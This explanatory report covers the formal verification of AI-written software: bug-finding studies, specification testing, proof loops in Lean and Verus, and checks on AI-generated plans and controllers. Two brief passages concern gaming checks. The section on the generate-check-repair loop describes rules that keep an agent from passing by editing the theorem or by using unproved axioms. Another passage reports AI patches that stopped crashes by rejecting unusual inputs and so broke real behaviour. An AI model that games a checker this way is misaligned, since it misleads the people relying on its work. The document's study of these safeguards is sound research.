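Much existing software has no specification, only rules implicit in the code. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as software behavior that conflicts with such a rule. It calls these rules "invariants", using the word more broadly than in loop proofs. The study measured how much it helps to give a model the rule in advance.

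Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes a test in which researchers collected 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, nine of them in the database SQLite, and gave the AI model Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. The model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. It succeeded if any input produced different results in the versions before and after the fix, so the repaired program served as the truth model for scoring. In some trials, the model also received the rule that the bug violated.

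| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

An informal correctness proof is an argument that the code obeys a rule, without a proof assistant to check the steps. Symbolic execution runs a program on unknown values and uses a solver to find inputs that reach a given point. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs. For symbolic execution with the rule, the model identified 13 bugs while reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two.

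The jump from 8 to 21 suggests that the model could reason about the code well enough and that working out what the code should do was harder. Some of the jump probably came from the hint itself, because the researchers supplied the one rule that the bug broke. A complete specification might contain hundreds of rules that the code obeys, and the model would have to check them all.

Models are improving at finding bugs without the rule. In the same code-review test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of the improvement may come from memory, because the newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024 without seeing any code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, the three models found none, one and five, respectively.

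### Testing a specification

One simple test is to try the specification on outputs already known to be right or wrong. For the list 5, 3, 7, a maximum specification should accept 7 and reject 0, 5 and 8. The weak version of MaxCorrect accepts all four. Vempaty and colleagues used an automated form of this test called Post2Exe, from VeriContest, the benchmark of contest problems. Post2Exe turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on good and bad outputs. Of 1,316 verified programs that had also passed their hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) passed Post2Exe and the accompanying checks, one of which covers the precondition. Many programs that appeared to work therefore had doubtful specifications, which hidden tests of the code would not have revealed.

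The choice of bad outputs matters. A specification that requires only that the result be at least as large as every item would reject 0 and 5 but accept 8, so a tester who tried only results that were too small would miss the fault. Running examples also checks only a sample of cases.

Mutation produces bad cases automatically. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and runs the verifier again. If the changed program still passes, either the change made no difference or the specification is too weak to detect it. The tool can also mutate the specification by removing a clause. Both clauses here are necessary, because a function that always returns the largest possible integer passes if the result doesn't have to be in the list, and a function that returns the first item passes if larger items are allowed. But mutation only varies what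 somebody has already written, so no small change to the sensor function or its truth model would reveal that the lowest reading means a broken wire.

A second author can find some of those omissions. If two authors write specifications from the same request without seeing each other's work, a solver can look for an input and output that one specification allows and the other forbids. For a sorting function, the solver might find an output that swaps two customers with the same surname, because only one author required equal items to keep their original order. Somebody then has to ask the user which behaviour is right. Agreement between the specifications is weaker evidence, because two language models trained on the Raft paper could produce the same wrong description of etcd.

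Human review is hard to avoid, since only people know what they wanted. But a reviewer can easily miss a detail such as the type of x in the Kimina example. A solver can help by showing examples of what a specification permits. Most people would find "for the list 5, 3, 7, this allows the answer 0" easier to judge than a formula. Replacing the reviewer with a language model is risky. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for Verus, a Rust verifier, in which language-model judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

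When a type of failure is already known, an engineer can write down the bad behaviour and prove that the specification forbids it in every case, instead of relying on sampling. Vempaty and colleagues are developing a version of this that turns the examples in a task description into statements that the specification must imply. It is also worth proving that at least one input satisfies the assumptions. No such proof exists for 3ˣ = 5 over the natural numbers, because the equation has no solution there.

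Known failures can also provide evidence for a rule that an AI system proposed. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026), a personal blog post, describes a tool that was given recorded runs of a small etcd program but no properties to check. The tool used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a specification and a safety rule, and a model checker found a violation. The violation matched an open etcd issue filed after Claude's training cutoff, so Claude was unlikely to have seen it. This is one case on one small program, and the match was recognisable only because someone had already reported the fault.

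Trying examples and proving that the assumptions are satisfiable take so little effort that there is hardly a reason to skip them. Adding a second author takes more effort but may reveal a requirement that the first forgot, though none of these remedies will reveal one that everyone forgot.

### How accurate does a simulator have to be?

A simulator is always somewhat wrong about the physical world, but a check can allow for this if the error has a known limit. Let m(x) be the safety margin that the simulator predicts from starting condition x, and m*(x) the margin of the real machine. If the two never differ by more than e, then

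m*(x) ≥ m(x) − e

The real margin is therefore positive wherever m(x) is greater than e, so the check must require m(x) to be greater than e at every x in the domain. The robot in the earlier grid example needed a predicted clearance of about 0.21 metres at each grid position to cover the positions in between. If the simulator's clearance can be wrong by 0.05 metres, the robot needs more than 0.26 metres.

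The value of e has to cover a whole run, and small errors can build up. Suppose the simulator adds an error of at most ε at each step, and each step can multiply the existing error by up to K. After T steps the total is at most

ε(1 + K + K² + … + K^(T−1))

With ε at one millimetre and 50 steps, this is 5 centimetres if K is 1. If K is 1.1, it is about 1.16 metres, which would make the check useless for a robot in an ordinary room.

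Engineers have to measure e by running the real machine, because they can't deduce it from the simulator. If they make n independent runs and take e to be the largest difference they observe, they can apply the formula for a clean series of tests, counting any difference above e as a failure. With 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of future runs under the same conditions will exceed e. After 300 runs, that is 1%. If the check passes with a margin above e everywhere, the engineers can claim, with 95% confidence, that the real robot will miss the wall in at least 99% of runs under those conditions. This claim is statistical even though the check covered every starting position in the simulator.

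Three hundred real runs without a collision would support the same 99% on their own, but the simulator also shows how much room there is for error. If the largest measured difference was 1 centimetre and the smallest predicted clearance was 20 centimetres, a collision would require an error twenty times the largest one observed, and an engineer may have physical reasons to rule that out. The measurements may also be valid for a new controller if it keeps the machine in conditions the engineers have already measured. The controller on the NASA truss and Aguilar Martín's planner both left those conditions. Planning with world models, the learned simulators that some robots use, carries the same risk.

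### Are partial specifications enough?

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells formal verification, so it benefits if customers believe that specifications require experts. Still, the results from Qian and colleagues support the claim for short programs. Claude Sonnet 5 produced verified code for 94% of tasks on the first attempt when people supplied the specification. When it had to write its own, about 60% of tasks ended with verified code and a complete specification. For longer programs, the proof can still be a large job, as it was for Wesselink and colleagues.

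One answer is that a specification can be useful without being complete. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* recommends a definition of correctness that rules out anything people would consider a bug, which would be hard for most projects to write. "The program never crashes" is much easier to state, and it means nearly the same thing for an image decoder as for a database. A developer can write it without knowing what the right output is.

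Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a large project of this kind, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report on the project, Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. It also found bugs that years of testing had missed, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with nearly 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. The guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof, but nobody had to write a full specification of an image decoder.

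"Never crashes" is a weak requirement because a program can meet it without doing its job. For example, a decoder that rejects every image never crashes. AI-written repairs show a milder form of this problem. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes tests at Northwestern University on 112 real security bugs. The newest Claude model tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but its patches passed the project maintainers' tests for the real fix only about 61% of the time. One PHP patch threw an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which prevented the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle.

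Many security flaws also cause no crash. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports that NOVA, an AI system from the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects. Only 8% were kinds that fuzzers usually catch. The company had not named the affected projects, so outsiders could not check the count. Developers have also been using fuzzers to find and fix crashes in open-source code since 2016, which would lower the share of crash-causing bugs among those that remain.

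A common flaw in the PHP, Java and Python projects was broken access control, where the software confirms who a user is but not whether that user may do what they asked. A partial specification can cover this too, for example by requiring that no request returns a record the user may not see. It leaves out everything else the program does, but somebody still has to write down who may see which records.

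## How far has complete checking of AI-written code come?

The best AI systems of late 2026 can nearly always prove that a short program satisfies its specification, if somebody supplies a good one. For whole software libraries, they have proved weaker properties, mainly that the code does not crash. They have achieved much less for code that runs several threads at once, calculates with fractions or keeps a lot of data between requests.

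### Generate, check and repair

Most of these results come from a loop in which an AI system writes a program, a proof or both, and a checker examines the work. If the checker rejects it, the AI system gets back a counterexample or the failed proof step, then revises the work and resubmits it. This continues until the checker accepts the work or the budget runs out.

The loop needs rules to stop an AI system from passing by changing what it has to prove. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, describe the rules for Rust-Prover, a tool made by their company, Asymptotic. Rust-Prover translates a Rust program and its specification into Lean, where AI agents try to prove the theorem that the program satisfies the specification. An agent may write the proof but may not change any byte of the theorem or the translated program. The proof may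 use only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the commands that make Lean accept a step without proof. Every accepted proof then has to pass again in a clean copy of the project. An agent can also return a theorem with reasons for judging it false.

One of their examples is a function that reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer, so that 123 becomes 321, and returns 0 if the reversed number doesn't fit. The code treats −2³¹ as a special case, because negating it would overflow, which was the fault in the sensor function. For any other number, the code removes the sign and then moves one digit at a time from the remaining input to the result. For 123, these two values change as follows:

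(123, 0) → (12, 3) → (1, 32) → (0, 321)

The truth model defines the same reversal using whole numbers of unlimited size. To prove that the code agrees with it, the agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, had to find an invariant. Its invariant was that neither value is negative and that finishing the reversal from the current pair, by the truth model's rules, gives the expected answer for the original input. This holds at the starting pair, (123, 0), and each step preserves it, so when no digits remain, the result is the expected answer. The agent needed three submissions and about two minutes.

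Letting an AI system retry is safer with a sound checker than with tests. If each wrong program independently has a 1% chance of passing a test suite, a system that submits a hundred wrong programs has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, whereas a sound checker would reject them all.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In a project published on 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, ran this kind of loop on 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from the libraries' fuzz tests.

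A fuzz test contains a short function, the entry point, that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The fuzzer calls this function with a great many strings and watches for crashes. Much of a specification is already there, since the entry point determines what can arrive (any string of bytes) and the fuzzer has a definition of failure (a crash). The main change is to replace the strings that the fuzzer happened to try with every string up to some length N:

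∀b with |b| ≤ N: A(b) ⇒ the run on b does not crash

Here b is a string of bytes and |b| is its length. A holds any other conditions, such as how much memory is available.

A proof can expose bugs that fuzzing misses. Suppose an image decoder reads the width and height from a file and reserves width × height × 4 bytes of memory, using 32-bit arithmetic. For an image of 32,768 by 32,768 pixels, the product is 2³², which wraps round to 0. The decoder reserves no memory and then writes pixels into memory that belongs to something else. A fuzzer that makes random changes to small files may never try those dimensions. A proof has to cover them, because it must show that every pixel lands inside the reserved memory for every width and height. The proof attempt fails at that step, which leads the AI system to the multiplication. The step can be proved if the decoder instead counts the pixels in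 64-bit arithmetic and rejects any image with 2³⁰ or more.

Several of the project's real bugs also involved memory. According to РБК-Україна, one was a counter that could fall below zero and cause a write outside the permitted range during decompression. Another was an out-of-range read that depended on the order of operations on open files. The bugs also included a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude repaired the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired versions.

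The proofs are about machine code, the instructions that a processor executes, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them. But they cover only the version for RISC-V, a family of processors that most laptops and phones don't use. Compiling the same source code for other families produces different instructions, to which the proofs don't apply. The proofs are also limited to single-threaded programs, with all their library code built into one file, running on a model of Linux rather than Linux itself.

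*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that average about 750,000 lines for each entry point. Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs independently of Claude, so people need to review only the 239 specifications and the models of the processor and of Linux.

The libraries were existing projects, written mainly by people, from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software. Claude wrote the specifications, proofs and repairs, so the project is better evidence about AI-written proofs than about AI-written programs. The same check would work on an AI-written library, though the library might need more rounds of repair because new code has not had years of fuzzing.

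In Anthropic's separate study of logic bugs, an AI code review found a flaw that a proof of this kind would not have ruled out. The flaw was in the firmware update process of Caliptra, a security component built into chips. According to Help Net Security, it could let the chip's root of trust, the part on which its other security checks depend, run unverified firmware, which a chip can do without crashing. The library project found one logic bug, which let users bypass a restriction on loading files, but its theorems don't rule out others.

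Some properties fall between "never crashes" and "does everything it should". kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing its output returns the original data. Checking this property would catch most mistakes in a compressor, but a program that left the data uncompressed would also satisfy it.

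### Proving that short programs give the right answer

For full correctness, the best evidence comes from much smaller programs. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, collected 1,006 programming-contest problems and wrote a specification, a Rust program and a proof for each. An AI agent did most of this work under human review, starting from solutions that contestants had published, so the programs are a mixture of human and AI work. The checker is Verus, a verifier for Rust. Of the ten models that Xie and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 did best overall:

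| Task | What the model received | Success on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program | Description in English | 97.51% |
| Write the specification | Description in English | 57.16% |
| Write the proof | Correct specification and program | 13.82% |
| Write all three | Description in English | 6.76% |

The first figure comes from running tests, so it isn't a rate of proven correctness. If failures at the three stages were unrelated, GPT-5.5's expected success rate when it had to do everything would be the product of the first three figures, 7.7%. This is close to the 6.76% it achieved.

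All ten models did worse at programming when given a formal specification instead of an English description. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.51% to 77.44%. A common mistake was to copy types that exist only in Verus specifications, such as integers of unlimited size, into code that had to run. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models had seen far more problems in English than in formal logic.

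The benchmark's own specifications needed repairs too. Human experts had reviewed them, but Xie and colleagues then ran the automated test Post2Exe and found 60 that accepted wrong answers. One was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list and returns −1 for both if the value is absent. The specification allowed impossible positions such as −9 and −8.

Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every program in the benchmark correct. The benchmark then had 1,007 problems, which gave 1,325 theorems because some specifications were split into parts. Three agents working in parallel took about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes, and Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check.

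This is the third task in the table, not the fourth. The agents received a specification and a program that existing Verus proofs had already shown to match, so every theorem was true. When an AI system has just written the program, the theorem may be false.

The result also depends on two translations. Serbanuta and colleagues first rewrote the specifications in a form that Rust-Prover accepts. They confirmed 658 of the new versions by running them on the benchmark's tests. An AI agent compared others with the originals, including a sample of 40 from the 178 that the tests couldn't handle. None of the specifications it reviewed was wrong.

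The second translation turned the Rust programs into Lean. To test it, the researchers ran the Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 inputs, and every output matched the Rust program's. By the zero-failure formula, there could still be faulty translations of about 3% of the programs in the whole benchmark, or some thirty programs, assuming that the 105 were a random sample and that the tests would have exposed any fault. The real figure is probably much lower because the translator builds on published research tools, but the evidence for this step is statistical.

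### Why the success rates differ so much

The success rate for writing proofs for these problems rose from 14% in May to 100% in October. To see why, Serbanuta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original task, with Verus as the checker, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Claude proved 18 (36%) on the first attempt and 49 (98%) within ten attempts. The newer model did better on its first attempts at these 50 problems than GPT-5.5 had done on the whole benchmark, and feedback from the checker accounted for most of its successes.

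Some of the improvement may come from memorization, because the Verus proofs had been public since May and Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than that. Memorization is less of a problem for the Lean proofs because there were none to copy, though a model could have reused a helpful invariant from the Verus version.

Small models have improved as well. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in all 43 attempts, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every effort setting from medium upward. Haiku 5.5's results also depended on effort. On ten particularly resource-intensive theorems, it stopped without a proof within about two minutes each at its lowest setting, but proved all ten at its two highest settings. A low success rate from an older model, or from one run at low effort, is therefore a poor guide to what current systems can prove.

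Extra attempts help more when the model gets feedback on earlier ones. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 200 of their problems. When it made ten separate attempts at each proof, its success rate rose from 10.5% to 20.5%. When it could instead read Verus's error messages and revise its last attempt, its success rate reached 48.5% after ten rounds.

These figures also test the 4/δ formula by Dantas and colleagues, which assumes that every attempt at a stage has the same chance of success, whatever the problem. If every problem had a 10.5% chance on each independent attempt, ten attempts would solve 67% of them. The actual figure was 20.5%, because GPT-5.5 could prove some of the theorems fairly reliably and had almost no chance with most of the others. Later rounds of revision also solved a smaller share of the remaining problems, falling from about 8% in the second round to about 3% in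 the tenth.

The run with Claude Opus 5.5 fits the assumption better. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, 62% of the rest at the second and 62% of those still left at the third. But the agents could test their proofs in Lean between official checks, so one check may represent many attempts. The formula may be a fair approximation when a model can solve every problem it receives, but with new code nobody can know in advance whether it can.

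A sound checker also makes it practical to try a cheap model first. In a second run, GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the current models in the study, attempted every theorem, and Claude Opus 5.5 attempted those Luna failed to prove. Luna proved 1,146 of the 1,325 theorems and Opus proved the rest. The recorded cost of the run was about a third of that of using Opus alone.

Some programming languages leave more to prove than others. In C, two parts of a program may hold the address of the same piece of memory, so a proof has to keep track of which part may change it. The verifier VeriFast handles this for C, Java and the parts of Rust where the compiler's usual protections are off. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) explains that VeriFast users may have to write loop invariants, supporting lemmas and instructions for when to unfold and refold definitions. In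 ordinary Rust, the compiler enforces strict rules about which parts of a program may change which data. Rust-Prover can therefore treat a program as a set of mathematical functions, which makes the proofs simpler.

Success rates also depend on how much has to be proved. The rates in *Verified but Vacuous* were high because most of the programs had no postcondition, and the rates in Qian and colleagues' study fell once the specification also had to be complete.

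The choice of tasks also matters. The median VeriContest program has 33 lines. While building the benchmark, Xie and colleagues dropped any problem that an AI agent couldn't verify in 20 minutes, or in another 20 with expert help. Wesselink and colleagues verified some much harder algorithms in Dafny. Nobody selects the functions in a real project for being easy to verify, and Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' code, where the specifications have to be written from scratch.

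### Checking new code against an old version

When the truth model is an old version of the program, nobody has to write a specification. Proving that the two versions agree on every input may still be hard, and many projects accept weaker evidence.

Runtime Verification, the company that employs Tolmach and Klaus, describes a project that rewrote C code from the Linux kernel in Rust. Its engineers first used differential fuzzing, which runs both versions on the same generated inputs and compares the results. They then translated part of the Rust code into Lean to prove that it was free of a certain class of bug. That proof covers every input, but only for that class of bug. The evidence that the Rust code does the same as the C code comes from testing a sample of inputs.

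Proving that two versions agree usually requires an invariant that connects them. Serbanuta and colleagues rewrote parts of 27 problems that their tools couldn't handle. In five, they split a list of pairs into two lists. The invariant is that the two lists have the same length and that the items at position i are the two halves of the old pair at position i. If every step preserves this, both versions end with the same data. In 17 other problems, they replaced text with plain bytes. This would lose information for accented letters, but the specifications allowed only basic English characters.

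They did not prove every rewrite equivalent. For a function that rotated a queue, they had a proof by induction and a comparison on 420,000 test cases. For two programs whose code they changed, they had exhaustive or differential testing plus a review. For some of the other changes, they relied on a written argument.

Optimisation raises a further question about what "agree" means. Suppose an AI system replaces the 32-bit calculation x × 2 / 2 with x. If arithmetic wraps round, this is wrong. For x = 2³⁰, doubling gives −2³¹ and halving that gives −2³⁰, so the old code returns a negative number and the new code a positive one. In C, however, the overflow is undefined, so A can exclude such inputs, as with the C function that adds one:

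A(x) ⇒ new(x) = old(x)

For this calculation, A(x) is −2³⁰ ≤ x < 2³⁰. A solver can confirm the equation over that range, and can find the failure at 2³⁰ if someone wrongly omits A. So the same replacement can be valid in one language and a bug in another, and a translator can easily get it wrong.

Hardware rewrites often change when a result appears. For example, an engineer may split a long calculation into two stages so that the chip can run faster, and the answer then arrives one clock cycle later. A checker that compared the two circuits cycle by cycle would reject the new one. It should instead verify that, when both circuits receive the same inputs, the new circuit's output at time t + 1 equals the old circuit's output at time t. Somebody also has to check that the rest of the chip still works with the delay.

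### Threads, fractions and large services

Anthropic's library proofs cover only single-threaded programs, so they avoid the problem of step orderings. VeriFast can verify programs with several threads, but a person or an AI model has to supply the annotations. Eisele's check of the inventory program was more limited because it covered only a model of the code.

Floating-point arithmetic breaks rules that proofs about ordinary numbers rely on. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results, so a proof can't freely regroup the terms of a sum. Xie and colleagues excluded problems with floating-point numbers because Verus did not support them. Serbanuta and colleagues replaced any floating-point square root in the benchmark's programs with a whole-number version because their tools had no model of floating-point arithmetic. For functions of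 one 32-bit number, such as the logarithms in RLibm, running the function on every input avoids the difficulty.

With databases, payment systems and other large services, proofs have mostly been about models of a small part. category.xyz describes one such proof for a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. It shows that an account will be able to cover the fees of any transaction the network accepts, even if other transactions reduce its balance before that one is carried out. The proof about the model took four person-weeks in July 2025, and people wrote it by hand because the AI agents of the time were not good enough. The company now thinks agents could do more than 95% of the work, which is plausible given the VeriContest results but still a guess. A separate argument is also needed to connect the model to the code that runs.

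The table gives the strongest claim for each type of code, including some from earlier sections.

| Type of code | Strongest claim | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication schemes found by AI | Exactly right for all matrices (Dumas and colleagues) | Ignores rounding errors |
| Short Rust programs | Satisfy a full specification, for all 1,007 problems (Serbanuta and colleagues) | Specification and correct program supplied |
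| Known algorithms in Dafny | Satisfy specifications that people approved, for 37 algorithms (Wesselink and colleagues) | People supervised the work |
| Compression | Decompressing returns the original data, for inputs under 1 GB (kirancodes.me) | Does not require the output to be smaller |
| Existing open-source libraries | 239 entry points do not crash (Anthropic) | One thread, RISC-V, modelled Linux; mainly human-written code |
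| C rewritten in Rust | No bugs of one class, for every input (Runtime Verification) | Agreement with the C code tested on samples |
| Several threads | Every ordering of two callers (Eisele) | A model, not the Java code |
| Floating point | Correctly rounded for every 32-bit input (Park and colleagues) | Single functions, not written by a language model |
| Large services | Accepted transactions can pay their fees (category.xyz) | Proof about a model, written by hand |

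## Can AI-generated plans and controllers be checked this way?

A plan that is a fixed list of actions is easier to check than most programs. If there is one starting situation and each action has one possible result, there is only one input to check, so the checker only has to simulate the plan once. Checking takes more work if the plan must succeed from many starting situations or if its actions can have several results. Controllers are harder still to check because they keep choosing actions for as long as the machine runs.

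### Simulating a fixed plan

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses the example of a truck that has to deliver a package to London. Planning researchers usually write such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file defines the possible actions, each with preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Another file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. Together, the two files are the truth model.

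VAL, a standard plan validator, starts from the initial facts and works through the plan one action at a time. Suppose the truck and the package are both in Paris, and the files list Paris and London as connected.

| Action | Preconditions | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Load the package | Truck and package in the same city | Truck in Paris, package in truck |
| Drive to London | Truck in Paris, cities connected | Truck in London, package in truck |
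| Unload the package | Package in truck | Truck in London, package in London |

Each action's preconditions hold when the action is applied, and the final facts include the goal, so VAL accepts the plan. If an AI system had put the drive first, VAL would have rejected the plan at the second action, because the truck would be in London while the package was still in Paris.

The time needed to check a plan grows in proportion to its length. The shortest solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs has 1,048,575 moves, and a computer would need only seconds to check it.

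The files list the two cities only as connected, so a real driver would still have to book a ferry.

### Several starts, branches and uncertain outcomes

Suppose the truck may start in either city. From London, the plan fails at the first action. A plan that works from both cities could begin with "go to Paris", defined so that it changes nothing if the truck is already there. The validator must then run two simulations. Each further unknown yes/no fact doubles that number, so it is soon better to use a SAT solver to search for a starting state from which the plan fails.

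A plan can contain branches, such as "if the truck is in London, drive to Paris first". Every path that can occur has to end at the goal, and the number of paths can double with each yes/no observation.

If an action can have more than one outcome, somebody has to decide whether the plan must work whatever happens or only with a certain probability. A plan to turn the key until the engine starts works only if the engine eventually starts. If each of 50 actions works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan works about 61% of the time. A validator whose files list only one outcome per action would accept that plan without warning.

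Complexity theorists classified these problems in the 1990s and early 2000s. Their results apply to the worst case for tasks written in a compact language such as PDDL, where n yes/no facts can produce 2ⁿ states.

| Situation | Deciding whether a plan exists | Checking a proposed plan |
|---|---|---|
| One start, certain outcomes | PSPACE-complete | Time proportional to its length |
| Many starts, no observations | EXPSPACE-complete | coNP-complete |
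| Uncertain outcomes, everything visible | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Uncertain outcomes, some facts hidden | 2-EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

A PSPACE problem needs a moderate amount of memory, but every known method for the hardest ones can take exponential time. EXPTIME allows exponential time, EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, and 2-EXPTIME allows time whose exponent is itself exponential. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to confirm, but ruling out every counterexample may take exponential time. The two PSPACE entries in the right-hand column are for a plan that is a compact program with limited memory and chooses each action from what it observes.

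As far as anyone knows, checking is easier than searching in all four situations, as it is for matrix multiplication schemes.

### Language models that plan

Early language models were very unreliable at planning. Much of the evidence came from PlanBench, a benchmark that includes Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks into a given arrangement. According to Corrêa and colleagues, PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan but can help with planning. They proposed LLM-Modulo, which applies the generate, check and repair loop to plans, using external checkers such as VAL.

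Recent language models can solve many planning tasks, despite earlier claims that language models can't plan. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps, and checked every proposed plan with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, solved 245. The best conventional planner, 2023 competition winner Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with half an hour per task.

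The researchers also replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. The number of tasks GPT-5 solved fell to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell only to 231. Gemini's reasoning showed that it had recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so it may have benefited from similar tasks in its training data. But in the other four domains, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total.

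The results vary considerably by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 16 of 45 in a planetary rover domain, where an older conventional planner solved 34. The conventional planners also needed only one processor core and far less energy.

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks, and a person would struggle to tell whether a plan with several hundred steps was one of the failures. Corrêa and colleagues discarded the plans that VAL rejected, and a model would probably solve more tasks if it could repair those plans and check them with VAL again. But all 360 tasks had one starting state and actions with predictable outcomes, so the results may not carry over to plans that have to cope with uncertainty.

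### Reachable sets and barrier certificates

A controller reads its sensors, chooses an action and then reads them again, so each decision affects the situation it faces next. The checker has to examine the controller and the machine it controls together, because checking one decision at a time misses this effect. Engineers call this a closed-loop analysis.

Suppose a car is 50 to 52 metres from a wall and approaching it at 19 to 20 metres per second. The controller brakes fully, which reduces the car's speed by 5 metres per second every second. As in abstract interpretation, a checker can calculate intervals that contain every state the car could be in after each second.

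| Time (seconds) | Speed (metres per second) | Distance to the wall (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 20 | 50 to 52 |
| 1 | 14 to 15 | 32.5 to 35.5 |
| 2 | 9 to 10 | 20 to 24 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 12.5 to 17.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 to 15.9 |

The states that the car can be in at a given time form its reachable set, and each row of the table describes a box around that set. The car always stops at least 10 metres short of the wall. If the brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second each second, the car at its fastest would need 50 metres to stop and could come to rest exactly at the wall. The check would fail if the brakes might be any weaker than that.

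This calculation covers four seconds of braking. Over a long drive, the boxes tend to grow with each step until they include crashes that can't happen. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that such guarantees typically cover only seconds, whereas cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is.

A barrier certificate has no time limit. It does for a physical system what an invariant does for a loop. For the car, let d be the distance to the wall and v the speed, and define

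B = d − v²/10

The car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so B is the distance it has to spare. The proof has three parts:

- At every start, B is at least 0. The smallest value is 50 − 40 = 10.
- In every crash, B is negative, because d is 0 while v is still positive.
- During full braking, d and v²/10 both shrink at the rate v, so B stays the same.

B therefore never becomes negative, and the car never crashes.

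A useful controller has to do more than brake, so suppose it chooses a new acceleration every half second. A choice is safe if B will still be at least 0 at the end of that half second, because the car can then brake fully and stop in time. If the car holds its speed at 20 metres per second, it travels 10 metres in the half second and then needs 40 to stop, or 50 metres in all. If it accelerates by 2 metres per second every second, it travels 10.25 metres, reaches 21 metres per second and then needs 44.1 metres to stop, or 54.35 in all. At 52 metres from the wall, the controller may therefore brake or hold its speed, but not accelerate at that rate.

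Rules like this define a control envelope, the set of actions that are safe in each state. Once someone has proved that every action in the envelope is safe, a checker only has to show that the AI-generated controller never chooses an action outside it.

The hard part is finding a suitable B. Here it comes from school physics, but for most machines it is far less obvious. Researchers have trained neural networks to propose such functions, and the grid-and-margin condition is one way to check a proposal. Teuber and colleagues quote specialists who consider doing this at scale an open problem.

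### Collision avoidance for aircraft

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has become the standard test case for checking neural-network controllers. Once a second it advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored the answers in a lookup table. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it, and these need less than 3 megabytes. But the networks also give answers for all the situations between the table's finite number of entries.

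Each network has 300 nodes that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Specifying which nodes have positive inputs would reduce the whole network to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse, but there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) possible combinations of positive and negative inputs. The Reluplex program avoids trying them one by one. It begins with a rough solution in which some nodes' outputs don't match their inputs, and repairs those nodes one at a time. It splits the problem into a positive and a negative case for a node only if it has to repair that node repeatedly. Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

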